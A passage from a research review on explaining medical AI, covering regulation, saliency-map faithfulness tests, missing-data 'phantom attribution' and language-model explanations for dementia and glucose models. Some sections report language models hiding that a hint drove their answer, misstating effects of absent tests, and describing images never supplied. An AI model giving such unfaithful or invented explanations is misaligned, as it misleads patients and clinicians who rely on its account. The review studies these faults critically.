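Transparency also affects whether the FDA regulates some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain programs that advise clinicians don't count as devices if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This exclusion gives developers of advisory software a reason to explain its outputs. It doesn't cover programs that process sensor signals or act without a clinician, so developers of closed-loop systems can't benefit from it.

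Texas goes further in requiring disclosure of AI use. A statute that took effect in January 2026 requires healthcare providers who use AI in a patient's treatment to tell the patient so by the day the treatment starts, except in emergencies. It does not require them to explain individual outputs.

### Questions for courts and regulators

Regulators will first have to decide which controllers count as AI. Under the AI Act, an AI system "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A single-threshold stimulator probably falls outside this definition. A predictive insulin controller is harder to classify, but a neural network trained to copy it would probably count as AI. The law could therefore impose different requirements on two pumps that give almost identical doses.

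A stimulator that detects low mood from brain recordings might fall under Annex III, as well as being high-risk as a medical device. Annex III includes systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include physiological characteristics. If a psychiatrist changed the patient's medication because of the stimulator's readings, that would be a decision by a deployer, and Article 86 might apply after all. The patient could then ask about the change of medication, though probably not about each change in the stimulation current.

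It is also unsettled who the deployer is once a patient takes the device home. The AI Act requires deployers to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but a clinic that sees a pump user twice a year can't watch her doses. If the clinic is still the deployer, it may need to monitor her remotely. If there is no deployer, no one is responsible for the deployer's duties.

Consent law has not settled whether opacity is material in its own right. A patient might know how often her pump causes severe lows and that it sets its own doses, but not that nobody can explain how it does so. If she then had a severe low and sued in a state that follows *Canterbury*, she would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable person who had also known this would have refused the pump. That would be difficult if the pump had the best results available, and easier if another pump with a readable rule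 had done equally well.

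## Whether saliency maps are accurate on multimodal medical scans

Much of the testing of post-hoc explanations for faithfulness has been on saliency maps of medical scans. Pumps and stimulators don't read scans, but a map of several scans has to get right something that matters for any device with several sensors, namely which measurement the model used. (Glucose and brain signals change over time, which brings further difficulties.)

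Someone with a suspected brain tumour usually has several types of MRI scan in one session, each taken with different scanner settings and treated as a separate modality. A T1 scan shows anatomy. A T1C scan is a T1 scan taken after injecting a contrast agent that makes some tumours bright. T2 and FLAIR scans are better at showing diseased or swollen tissue. The four scans line up, so every spot in the brain has four values, and a model may depend on only one of them. For example, its answer might depend on how the edge of the tumour looks on the T1C scan but not on the T1 scan. A correct saliency map therefore has to identify both the place and the modality, and a map that marks the tumour equally on all four scans when the model used only one is wrong about the other three.

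### Sixteen methods on one tumour task

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, tested whether existing methods could do this. They trained a network to classify gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as low-grade or high-grade, which affects treatment and prognosis. The network took all four scans as input and classified 87.8% of test cases correctly. They applied 16 post-hoc methods to the network. Some, such as SmoothGrad, calculate how the output would respond to tiny changes in each pixel. Others, such as LIME, hide parts of the image. GradCAM uses the activity in one of the network's late layers.

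Jin and colleagues measured how much each modality mattered to the network by computing Shapley values, which divide credit for the network's accuracy among the four scans. They removed a scan by setting all its values to zero. (A network may react to the blank scan itself, a problem that also arises when a patient has missed a test.) Four scans give only 16 combinations, so they could measure the network's accuracy on every one. They then added up the importance each saliency map gave to each scan and compared the resulting ranking with the Shapley ranking.

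Most maps ranked the scans by importance roughly correctly. For 13 methods, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, though it varied a lot from case to case. The other three methods, including GradCAM, produce a single map for all four scans, so they can't distinguish between them.

Jin and colleagues also devised a score for place and modality together, called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI):

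$$\text{MSFI} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here *φₘ* is the importance of modality *m*, and *pₘ* is the share of the map's importance on that scan that falls inside the tumour. Suppose T1C has an importance of 0.3 and FLAIR 0.1, and the other two scans have none. If 60% of the map's importance on T1C and 20% on FLAIR falls inside the tumour, the score is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5.

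On real patients' scans, the methods' average scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.54. But a low score there could mean that the map correctly showed the network using something outside the tumour. Jin and colleagues therefore made a second set of scans with artificial tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. The shape on the T1C scan always matched the grade, the shape on the FLAIR scan matched it 70% of the time, and the other two scans gave no information about the grade. They trained a network on these scans, then tested it on scans where the two shapes contradicted each other. The network was right 99% of the time when T1C had the correct shape and never when FLAIR did, so it was relying on T1C alone.

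A faithful map would have put nearly all its T1C importance inside the tumour. The best method put 49% there, and 14 of the 16 methods put 23% or less. The test was lenient even so, because the score doesn't count anything a map highlights on the other scans, whose importance was set to zero.

The table gives results for seven of the methods. In the deletion test, Jin and colleagues removed the most important features first and measured how much further accuracy fell than when they removed features at random. Higher numbers are better in every column.

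| Method | Order of scans | MSFI, real tumours | MSFI, artificial tumours | Deletion test | Doctors' rating (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| DeepLift | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
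| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| GradCAM | none | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

LIME did best of the 16 methods in the deletion test but close to worst on the artificial tumours. The two tests used different networks, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a developer choosing a method would draw opposite conclusions about LIME from them.

Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement. One said that 90% of the time spent reading such scans goes on the T1C. The doctors barely agreed (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they seem to have rated maps for only two cases. On average they rated SmoothGrad highest, although only 3% of its T1C importance fell inside the artificial tumours.

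Jin and colleagues noticed that the doctors tended to assume the maps were faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's answer according to whether the map looked right. This is a reasonable way to catch errors if maps look worse when the network is wrong. For 12 methods, the MSFI scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by more than chance would explain, but they overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from one map whether the network's answer was correct.

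### Later tests on brain scans

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, ran a much larger test on scans from about 45,000 people. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. Normally a network could estimate these from other structures, since the sizes of different structures vary together with head size and age. Siegel and colleagues statistically removed this shared variation, so that a network could predict the corrected measurement only from the structure itself. When they deleted the structure from the images, the networks' predictions became almost worthless, which confirmed that any importance a saliency map assigned outside the structure was an error.

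GradCAM often missed the right structure, as it had in the tumour study. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network, highlighted large areas unrelated to the task. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, although Jin and colleagues had found its results on artificial tumours very poor. This doesn't settle whether SmoothGrad can be trusted on multimodal scans. The networks in the later study read one type of scan at a time, so a map could not attribute the answer to the wrong type.

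Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ordinary photographs, and the ranking reversed. GradCAM and LRP did well, and SmoothGrad did worse. Developers created many of these methods for photographs of objects with sharp outlines, so doing well on photographs is little reason to trust a method on brain scans.

The problem remains with newer networks. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for 165 brain MRI images on which experts had outlined the tumour. With the best combination of network and saliency method, the map's most important point was inside the tumour 25.5% of the time, and with many combinations it was inside less than 10% of the time. For the three vision transformers, a more recent design, GradCAM placed 33–42% of the importance around the border of the image. Either the maps were wrong or the networks were not using the tumour,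 and comparing the maps with the outlines can't show which.

For the same reason, a map that fits the tumour better is not necessarily more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied a training procedure that encourages a tumour classifier to produce consistent GradCAM maps. The procedure raised the share of importance inside the annotated region from 11.2% to 18.0% but hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. Akter and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how well the map matches the tumour separately from how much the classifier relies on the tumour, because training can improve the match without making the map a more accurate guide to that reliance.

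### Testing a map without knowing the model's reasons

There is no known correct explanation to compare a saliency map with when a network is trained on scans from ordinary patients, but researchers can still test the map by changing the image, the network or its training data.

The crudest test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. A network with random weights can't tell a tumour from healthy tissue, so its map should look quite different from before. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) summarises their finding that some methods worked independently of what the network had learned, which suggests that they were detecting structure in the image. Guided Backpropagation failed the test but came first on Jin and colleagues' artificial tumours, perhaps partly because it traces visible edges. Passing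 the test proves little, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place. GradCAM, for example, passed in 2018 but later failed on brain scans.

A stricter test is to plant a cue that the network has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took photographs of easily confused bird species and assigned each photograph one of two labels at random. They altered every image that had one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Nothing else in the images could predict the label, so a network that was right more than 95% of the time must have relied almost entirely on the altered region. A correct map would therefore have put nearly all its importance there. SHAP did best, putting 69% of the importance in the altered region on average, but that region covered 40%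 of the image on average, and SHAP's success depended heavily on the type of alteration.

Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This could matter in medicine, where a model may classify a scan as healthy because it lacks some feature. The test's main weakness is that it examines a network built for it, so a method that works on a watermark may fail on the subtle patterns that a clinical network has learned.

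Deletion tests can examine the clinical network itself. If a map is faithful, removing the areas it ranks highest should quickly lower the network's confidence. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a network that classified breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They measured the area under the confidence curve as patches were deleted, where lower is better. When they made the network skip the deleted patches, GradCAM scored 0.336 and deletion in random order scored 0.512, so the map had identified areas that mattered. When they painted the patches black instead, using the same maps and network, the scores were 0.347 and 0.355, and GradCAM looked hardly better than random order. The network was right for only 57% of test cases, so a more accurate one might give different results.

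Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, explain that the method of deletion matters because whatever replaces the deleted part, such as a black patch, can itself convey information through its shape. Duplicate information can also make deletion tests misleading, especially on multimodal scans. If a tumour is equally clear on T1C and FLAIR, deleting it from T1C alone may not change the output, even though the network was using both. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the map was mistaken to highlight T1C.

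### Methods that disagree

Different saliency methods can give opposite results for the same network. Siegel and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's age from a brain scan, then applied several methods to scans of patients with multiple sclerosis and of healthy people. LRP indicated that the network gave the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, more weight in patients than in healthy people, while SmoothGrad indicated that it gave them less.

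Explanation methods commonly disagree outside brain imaging too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, a version of SHAP, and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted each other on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between methods is typically below 0.5.

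*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some disagreement between saliency maps is legitimate because the methods compute different quantities. A network's output may change sharply when a pixel gets slightly brighter but hardly at all when the pixel is removed, so maps of these two effects could differ and both be correct. The difference is useful to a researcher who knows what each method computes, but a patient sees only a coloured picture and will probably assume it shows what the network used.

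To compare a map with a lesion's outline, researchers often count only the pixels above a chosen level of importance, and this cut-off can even change which method seems best. Aksoy compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, and LIME came fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with 0.7. A manufacturer could choose the cut-off that favours its product, so a claim that a map overlaps well with lesions means little without results for a range of cut-offs.

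### Maps that follow whatever stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps reflect what a network has learned or just what is visually striking in the image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs:

- In the informative version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it gave no clue to the answer.
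- In the plain version, no photograph had it.

The networks trained on the informative version used the watermark. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 when the watermark still gave a clue and 0.79 when it no longer did.

Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance whichever version a network had been trained on, even if the network had never seen a watermark. If the maps reflected learning, the area should have stood out mainly for networks that had learned to use the watermark. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether a network had trained on the informative or the balanced version explained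 only 2–3%.

An edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues also reversed how brightness values were stored, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones, and retrained the networks on the same pictures. Accuracy stayed about the same. But with two of the methods, including a version of SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it, which means those maps depended on an arbitrary choice about file encoding.

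A map might highlight an uninformative watermark without being wrong, because the network may need to account for the watermark to identify the animal underneath. This can't explain the result for networks trained without watermarks, though a feature might attract some importance because it is unfamiliar. Clark and colleagues found that novelty did have an effect, but usually a smaller one than the presence of the watermark.

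Tumours often stand out on scans, which can make a poor saliency method look accurate. Contrast agent brightens many high-grade gliomas on the T1C scan, the scan doctors most want a map to highlight. A method that only follows brightness would mark the right place on the right scan whatever the network was using. Suppose most of the high-grade training cases came from one hospital, and the network had learned to recognise that hospital's scanner. The map could still highlight the tumour, and a doctor might take this as proof that the network had assessed the tumour properly.

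Clark and colleagues used everyday photographs, one type of network and the methods' default settings, and they didn't test SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Their percentages may not apply to scans, since the ranking of methods reversed between photographs and brain scans. But Siegel and colleagues saw a similar tendency in brain scans, where LRP did much better on the large, high-contrast ventricles than on structures that blend into their surroundings.

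### What a doctor or patient can conclude from a map

Doctors and patients can't conclude from an untested map that the model relied on the highlighted area. A doctor who shows a patient a tumour coloured red and says "this is why the program recommends surgery" is claiming more than the map supports. She can say what the program recommended and how often it is right, and she can point out the tumour on the original scan. A sensible-looking map is also no reason for her to trust a particular answer more, since the maps in Jin and colleagues' study gave little warning of errors.

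Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, note that saliency maps don't show how a region contributes to the prediction. Even a faithful map might mark the rim of a tumour without showing whether the model responded to the rim's brightness, thickness or ragged outline.

To justify a stronger conclusion, developers would have to test the saliency method on the kind of model and scans that the clinic uses. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models that are certain to use a known feature. For multimodal scans, that feature should sometimes be on one scan and sometimes on another, and it should be faint as often as bright, so that a method can't pass the test just by highlighting high-contrast areas. The maps should also locate the feature more accurately than an edge filter applied to the same scans.

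Developers would then need to run deletion tests on the clinical model itself, removing the marked area from one scan at a time and from several together, and filling the gap in more than one way. If the output changed as the map implied in 95 of 100 patients, a doctor could tell the next patient that the model's answer very probably depended on the area the map marked. If that area were just a scanner label, that would be a good reason to ignore the answer.

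## Explanations when tests are missing or a language model writes them

Most evaluations of saliency maps use patients with a full set of scans, but many patients have had only some of the tests used to train the model. Someone at a memory clinic may have had an MRI scan but no amyloid PET, an expensive scan for the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. The model may still need a value for the missing scan, so its developers have to choose one. An explanation can then attribute some of the model's output to a test the patient never had. If a language model turns the attribution scores into prose, as is increasingly common, the prose may present that attribution as a finding.

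Kamalov measured both problems in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). The study's model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking short of dementia, will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses demographics, cognitive tests, and four other kinds of data: MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid, and a gene that affects risk. For the 307 people in a large research cohort who had complete data, Kamalov hid every combination of those four, recorded the prediction and its explanation, then restored the hidden data to see what changed.

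### Phantom attribution

Kamalov calls credit given to an absent modality phantom attribution, and measures it as a share of all the credit in the explanation. If *M* is the set of absent modalities, *K* is the number of modalities, and *φₖ* is the Shapley value of modality *k*, the share is

$$\text{PAM} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\varphi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\varphi_k|}$$

Suppose the baseline risk is 30%, and the model estimates a 45% risk for a woman who has had no PET scan. The explanation attributes +15 points to her cognitive tests, −5 to her MRI, and +5 to PET. The phantom share, the part of the explanation about a scan she never had, is 5 / (15 + 5 + 5), or 20%.

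Kamalov compared five ways of handling the gap. The third column below gives the chance that the model ranks a random person who develops dementia above a random person who doesn't.

| Method | What the model receives for an absent test | Ranking accuracy | Phantom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | The average value in the training data | 0.881 | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | Twenty estimates based on the patient's other results | 0.892 | 22.6% |
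| Indicator | The average value and a flag marking the test as absent | 0.897 | 11.7% |
| Placeholder | A learned code for "absent" | 0.893 | 13.5% |
| Dropout | Nothing | 0.895 | 13.1% |

The phantom share was 5–10% with one test absent and 28–45% with all four absent. PET received the most credit and was also missing most often from the cohort's incomplete records. Because the five methods predicted about equally well, a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the differences in phantom attribution.

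The result also depends on the baseline. Kamalov had planned to use an imaginary patient with average values for everything. Against that baseline, mean imputation had a phantom share of zero, because filling in the average leaves the test at its baseline value. The table instead uses a sample of real patients, against which a filled-in average can get a nonzero score. For example, suppose the model would give the woman a risk of 10% with a clear PET scan, 60% with a positive one, and 30% with the average value. If half of all patients have positive scans, her average risk over real scan results is 35%, so the filled-in average gets a score of −5 points. A manufacturer that uses mean imputation could therefore truthfully report no phantom attribution by choosing the average patient as the baseline.

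### Whether credit to an absent test is always an error

A filled-in value affects the model's output. An explanation that gave it no credit would leave part of the prediction unexplained or wrongly attribute that part to another test. Phantom attribution can therefore be faithful to the model's computation, but it is a mistake to treat the score as evidence about the patient.

A missing test can also be informative, since doctors tend to order tests for people they are worried about. Kamalov suggests that some of the credit under the placeholder and dropout methods reflects this, and acknowledges that the measure can't separate this credit from credit for invented values. This seems unlikely here, because Kamalov trained those models on complete records with tests removed at random, so the models could not have learned anything about a patient from a missing test.

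In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) labeled informative absence explicitly. Their model predicts which psychiatric patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days, and 60% of visits had no clear record of how much the patient exercised. They split this input into whether anyone had documented exercise and what the record showed. A doctor who sees a prediction attributed partly to "exercise not documented" is less likely to mistake that for a fact about the patient's habits.

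Researchers have not agreed on a general rule for handling missing inputs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) call the problem "open and context-dependent" in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*. They found that filling gaps before computing Shapley values biases the scores, and they cite similar results from *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024), where different filling methods led to different scores. Li and colleagues studied a model's average reliance on each input across a population, so the bias for a single patient could be larger or smaller.

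A clear label would solve most of the problem for a patient: "You have not had this scan. The model used an average result instead, which lowered your estimate by 5 points."

### Language models as writers

A list of Shapley values is hard to read, so people have good reason to want prose. In *NEURON* (2026), reports written by a language model scored 0.79 for how well they made sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP output. The reports covered inputs that accounted for 94% of the SHAP credit.

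A language model can also copy scores accurately. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, reports that 99 of 100 sampled explanations fully matched the patient's record and the SHAP ranking, while the other gave a figure as 92 instead of 93. Results were much worse in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026), where a language model explained predictions of death in intensive care, apparently without seeing the SHAP scores. Across 14 cases, its explanations averaged 0.67 for plausibility but only 0.17 for agreement with SHAP, and half of them mentioned none of the top SHAP inputs.

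Even a perfect copy is only as good as the scores. If 20% of the credit belongs to a scan that never took place, an accurate writer will include that too. To study this, Kamalov had four language models write 51,200 reports about 40 of the 307 patients. Three were small open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model. Each wrote under four conditions:

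- With the basic prompt, it received the scores and a list of the tests the patient had had.
- With the explicit prompt, it also received the names of the absent tests and an instruction to mention them.
- With the template, it filled in fixed fields, including one for the expected effect of obtaining each absent test.
- With checking, a program tested the claims in the completed template and sent back any that failed, for up to three rounds of revision.

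When the prompt explicitly named the absent tests, the open-weight models acknowledged 88% of them, up from 48% with the basic prompt, and the share of claims that cited an absent test as evidence fell from 2.1% to 0.1%. Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged 90% without being told which tests were absent. But the explicit prompt also led the smallest model to report that a test was missing when the patient had had it, in 1.8% of its reports. This never happened with the template, where a model could enter "none".

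Kamalov also reports that the odds of a claim citing an absent test doubled as the phantom share of attribution rose from 0% to 100%. A phantom share of 20% would therefore raise the odds by only about 15%.

### What checking corrected

The most useful sentence in such a report may be the one about whether to have another test. To check statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction, Kamalov restored the test and counted a shift of at least 10 percentage points in the predicted risk as a change.

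| Condition | Correct statements, open-weight models | Correct statements, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 39% | 17% |
| Explicit prompt | 27% | 6% |
| Template | 41% | 82% |
| Template with checking | 69% | 99.9% |

Before checking, the language models' statements were guesses, because the scores don't show what a missing test would have found. Across all conditions, 71% of the open-weight models' statements said that the test would change the prediction, but it did so in only 26% of cases. A program that always printed "this test would not change the prediction" would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the open-weight models were even after checking.

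The checking program could correct these statements because it had the hidden results, but a clinic doesn't have the result of a scan the patient hasn't had. Developers could instead run the model on several possible results and report the range, such as a risk of 10% if the scan is clear and 60% if it is positive.

Checking did not correct mistakes about whether an input raised or lowered the risk. About 12–14% of the open-weight models' claims about direction contradicted the scores, with or without checking. The program missed most of these claims because reports often indicate direction through a heading or a list. In one sample it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. Checked reports contained fewer direction errors, but only because they were shorter. Model size made more difference than checking. The error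 rate was 26% for the smallest model, 8% for the largest open-weight one, and almost zero for Sonnet 5.5.

A second language model annotated 50 of the open-weight reports, and a memory clinic doctor confirmed its annotations. Twenty-seven of the reports gave the wrong direction for at least one input or got a fact about the patient wrong, such as their sex. The checking program had flagged none of them.

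Kamalov's study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It covers one disease, and the reports describe only 40 people, all of whom had agreed to tests that many patients decline. Language models also did most of the assessment of the writing. The open-weight models acknowledged absent tests at similar rates for 60 other patients whose tests really were missing, which is some reassurance. The prediction model doesn't control any treatment, so the study can't show what phantom attribution would do in a closed-loop device.

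### Models that explain their own answers

Some language models answer medical questions themselves and then explain their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are unlikely to be introspection, because the model generates them the same way as its answers and has no separate access to how it reached those answers.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. Blanking out one step's evidence at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, the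 test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question.

The study's test with hints is more convincing. When the question included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74–85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A patient who writes "my sister thinks it's my thyroid" could get a confident medical argument for thyroid disease with no sign that her remark had prompted it. The ten laypeople in the study rated all three models' responses to patients' questions about equally well, while five doctors saw clear differences between them.

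Earlier models had similar problems. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for one exam question always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had little effect on its answers. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the patient's mental state, which was among the strongest influences on its answers.

Missing data makes self-explanations worse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose missing scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, it reported disease more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told she has melanoma.

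Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten models whether a missing input would change their answers, then supplied it. In a task about film genres, the models typically predicted a change for about 10% of films, but 70% of answers changed. When a model said it had too little information, it was usually right, but it said so for only 14% of the answers that later changed. These tasks were not medical. The open-weight models Kamalov tested made the opposite mistake and overstated the value of missing tests.

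Self-explanations have some value. Javadov and colleagues report that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help to predict how a model will respond to related inputs. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that written reasoning helped radiologists check for errors and finish reports faster. But the radiologists could compare the text with the X-ray, and a patient usually has only the text.

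### A device with a failed sensor

These findings suggest, though they don't show, that explanations could mislead the user of a closed-loop device when a sensor fails. A future insulin pump, for example, might use a model that includes heart rate. If the heart-rate sensor slipped during a run and the pump filled in the user's usual resting rate, the model would underestimate how much her glucose will fall, and the pump would give too much insulin. If the app then listed "heart rate" among the reasons for the dose, she may think the dose accounted for her run.

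*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a heart monitor that sends data on each heartbeat to a server, where a language model turns the highest SHAP scores into a report for a clinician. The model's prompt lists a "measured value" for each input. If a sensor fails and its value is filled in, the prompt would presumably still present that value as a measurement unless the developers add a flag.

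A flag helps only if the device detects the failure. It was known which tests the dementia model was missing, but a loose sensor can keep sending wrong readings. However, a pump may have a good reading from five minutes earlier, which is probably a better substitute than an average of other people's readings.

Manufacturers could apply Kamalov's method to their own devices by taking recordings made with every sensor working, hiding one sensor's data, and comparing the resulting doses and explanations with the originals. This would also show how large the dosing error is, which matters more to the user than the explanation. If the error is dangerous, the pump needs a fixed rule for sensor failure, such as giving no extra doses until the signal returns.

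### What fluent prose can hide from a patient

One of the 50 annotated reports treated missing MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genetic results as reassuring negative findings. A patient who heard this from her doctor would believe four tests had found nothing wrong, when she had not had any of them. She would have no reason to ask for the tests, so she would not get to choose whether to have them, which should have been part of her decision.

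She also might not be able to tell how uncertain the estimate was. When Kamalov's prompt named the missing tests, Sonnet 5.5 tended to write more confidently about predictions when the dementia model was less certain of them. A missing test is also easier to overlook in a well-written paragraph than in a table of results.

A clinician could give a patient more useful information without explaining her individual prediction. In Kamalov's experiment, adding a PET scan changed the estimated risk by at least 10 points in 26–43% of cases, depending on how the model had filled in the missing scan result. Adding the genetic test changed it that much in only 3–10% of cases. A patient who knew this could decide whether either test was worth having before she relied on the estimate.

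## Explanations of models that read glucose and brain signals

The inputs of a closed-loop device tend to change together. People take insulin when they eat, and each glucose reading or sample of brain activity closely resembles the one before it. This makes it hard for a model to learn the separate effect of each input, and for an explanation to show how much each one contributed to the model's output.

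### Two networks with nearly equal errors

Post-hoc explanation has had one clear success with glucose models. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) used SHAP to find a dangerous fault that did not show in ordinary error figures. They trained two neural networks on six weeks of one woman's records to forecast her glucose from her current reading, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. The plain network received these inputs directly. The filtered network was identical except that fixed curves first converted her doses and meals into estimates of the insulin still active and the carbohydrate not yet absorbed.

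On ten further days of records, the typical error in forecasting glucose 30 minutes ahead was 21.43 mg/dL for the plain network and 21.67 for the filtered one, so a developer going by accuracy would have slightly preferred the plain network. Prendin and colleagues plotted the SHAP scores for every moment in the training records. High insulin tended to raise the plain network's forecast, whereas in the filtered network insulin mostly lowered the forecast and carbohydrate raised it, consistent with their effects on glucose in the body.

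They also simulated a program that used each network to recommend extra insulin after meals. If glucose was above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal, the program tried a range of doses and chose the dose *i* with the lowest cost:

$$J(i) = (\hat{G}_i - 120)^2 + 10\,i^2$$

Here *Ĝᵢ* is the glucose forecast after dose *i*, 120 is the target, and the last term discourages large doses. The plain network forecast a rise in glucose after any dose, so the program never recommended insulin. With the filtered network, the program recommended a median of one extra dose per meal, and the median time in the target range rose from 60.9% to 80.7%.

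The plain network did little harm here because the program acted only on high glucose. Without that condition, a forecast of 80 mg/dL could have led the program to give insulin to raise glucose to 120.

The evidence is limited to one patient and five meals, and the improvement happened only in a simulation. Prendin and colleagues chose the patient because she had logged her meals and insulin more fully than the other 11 people in the dataset, one of whom had announced only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. An engineer could also have found the fault without SHAP by adding a unit of insulin to the plain network's input and checking whether the forecast rose.

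### Later tests of glucose models

Researchers have since found the same fault in other networks. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) describes work by Zou and colleagues in which models that forecast well treated insulin as raising glucose, or carbohydrate as lowering it. Many of these models ranked possible treatments no better than chance. But *Exploring Nutritional Influence on Blood Glucose Forecasting for Type 1 Diabetes*, by Annuzzi, Apicella and colleagues, mentions an earlier network, trained on six people, in which SHAP gave both inputs the right direction.

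In the most direct test, which uses no attribution, Zhang, Que and Wang (*PMB-NN*, 2026) trained several kinds of network on records from 25 people with automated insulin systems. They then added up to 2 units of insulin to the input at moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, and checked whether the glucose forecast fell or stayed level. The table gives the median share of forecasts that fell or stayed level with 2 units added.

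| Network | Forecast fell or stayed level |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1% |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 11% |
| Transformer | 41% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 71% |
| The same convolutional network, trained with a physiological equation | 85% |

The equation in the last row has four parameters for each person, and insulin can only lower glucose in it. Training penalized the network for departing from the equation as well as for missing the measured glucose. This helped, and the network's forecasts were about as accurate as those of competing models, but extra insulin still raised about 15% of its forecasts.

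Zhang and colleagues also fitted the equation on its own. They estimated a person's usual glucose level, and how fast glucose returns to it, more reliably than how strongly insulin and carbohydrate affect glucose. So even with a readable equation, several weeks of ordinary records may not be enough to tell how much one unit of insulin lowers a particular person's glucose.

Besides meals, automated dosing is part of the reason. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) used a simulator in which a controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. In the simulated records, each extra unit of background insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, but when the researchers varied the insulin deliberately, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Manufacturers would probably train future models on records from automated pumps, which already respond to glucose in this way,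 so more such records would not remove the problem.

### Two rules that fit the same records

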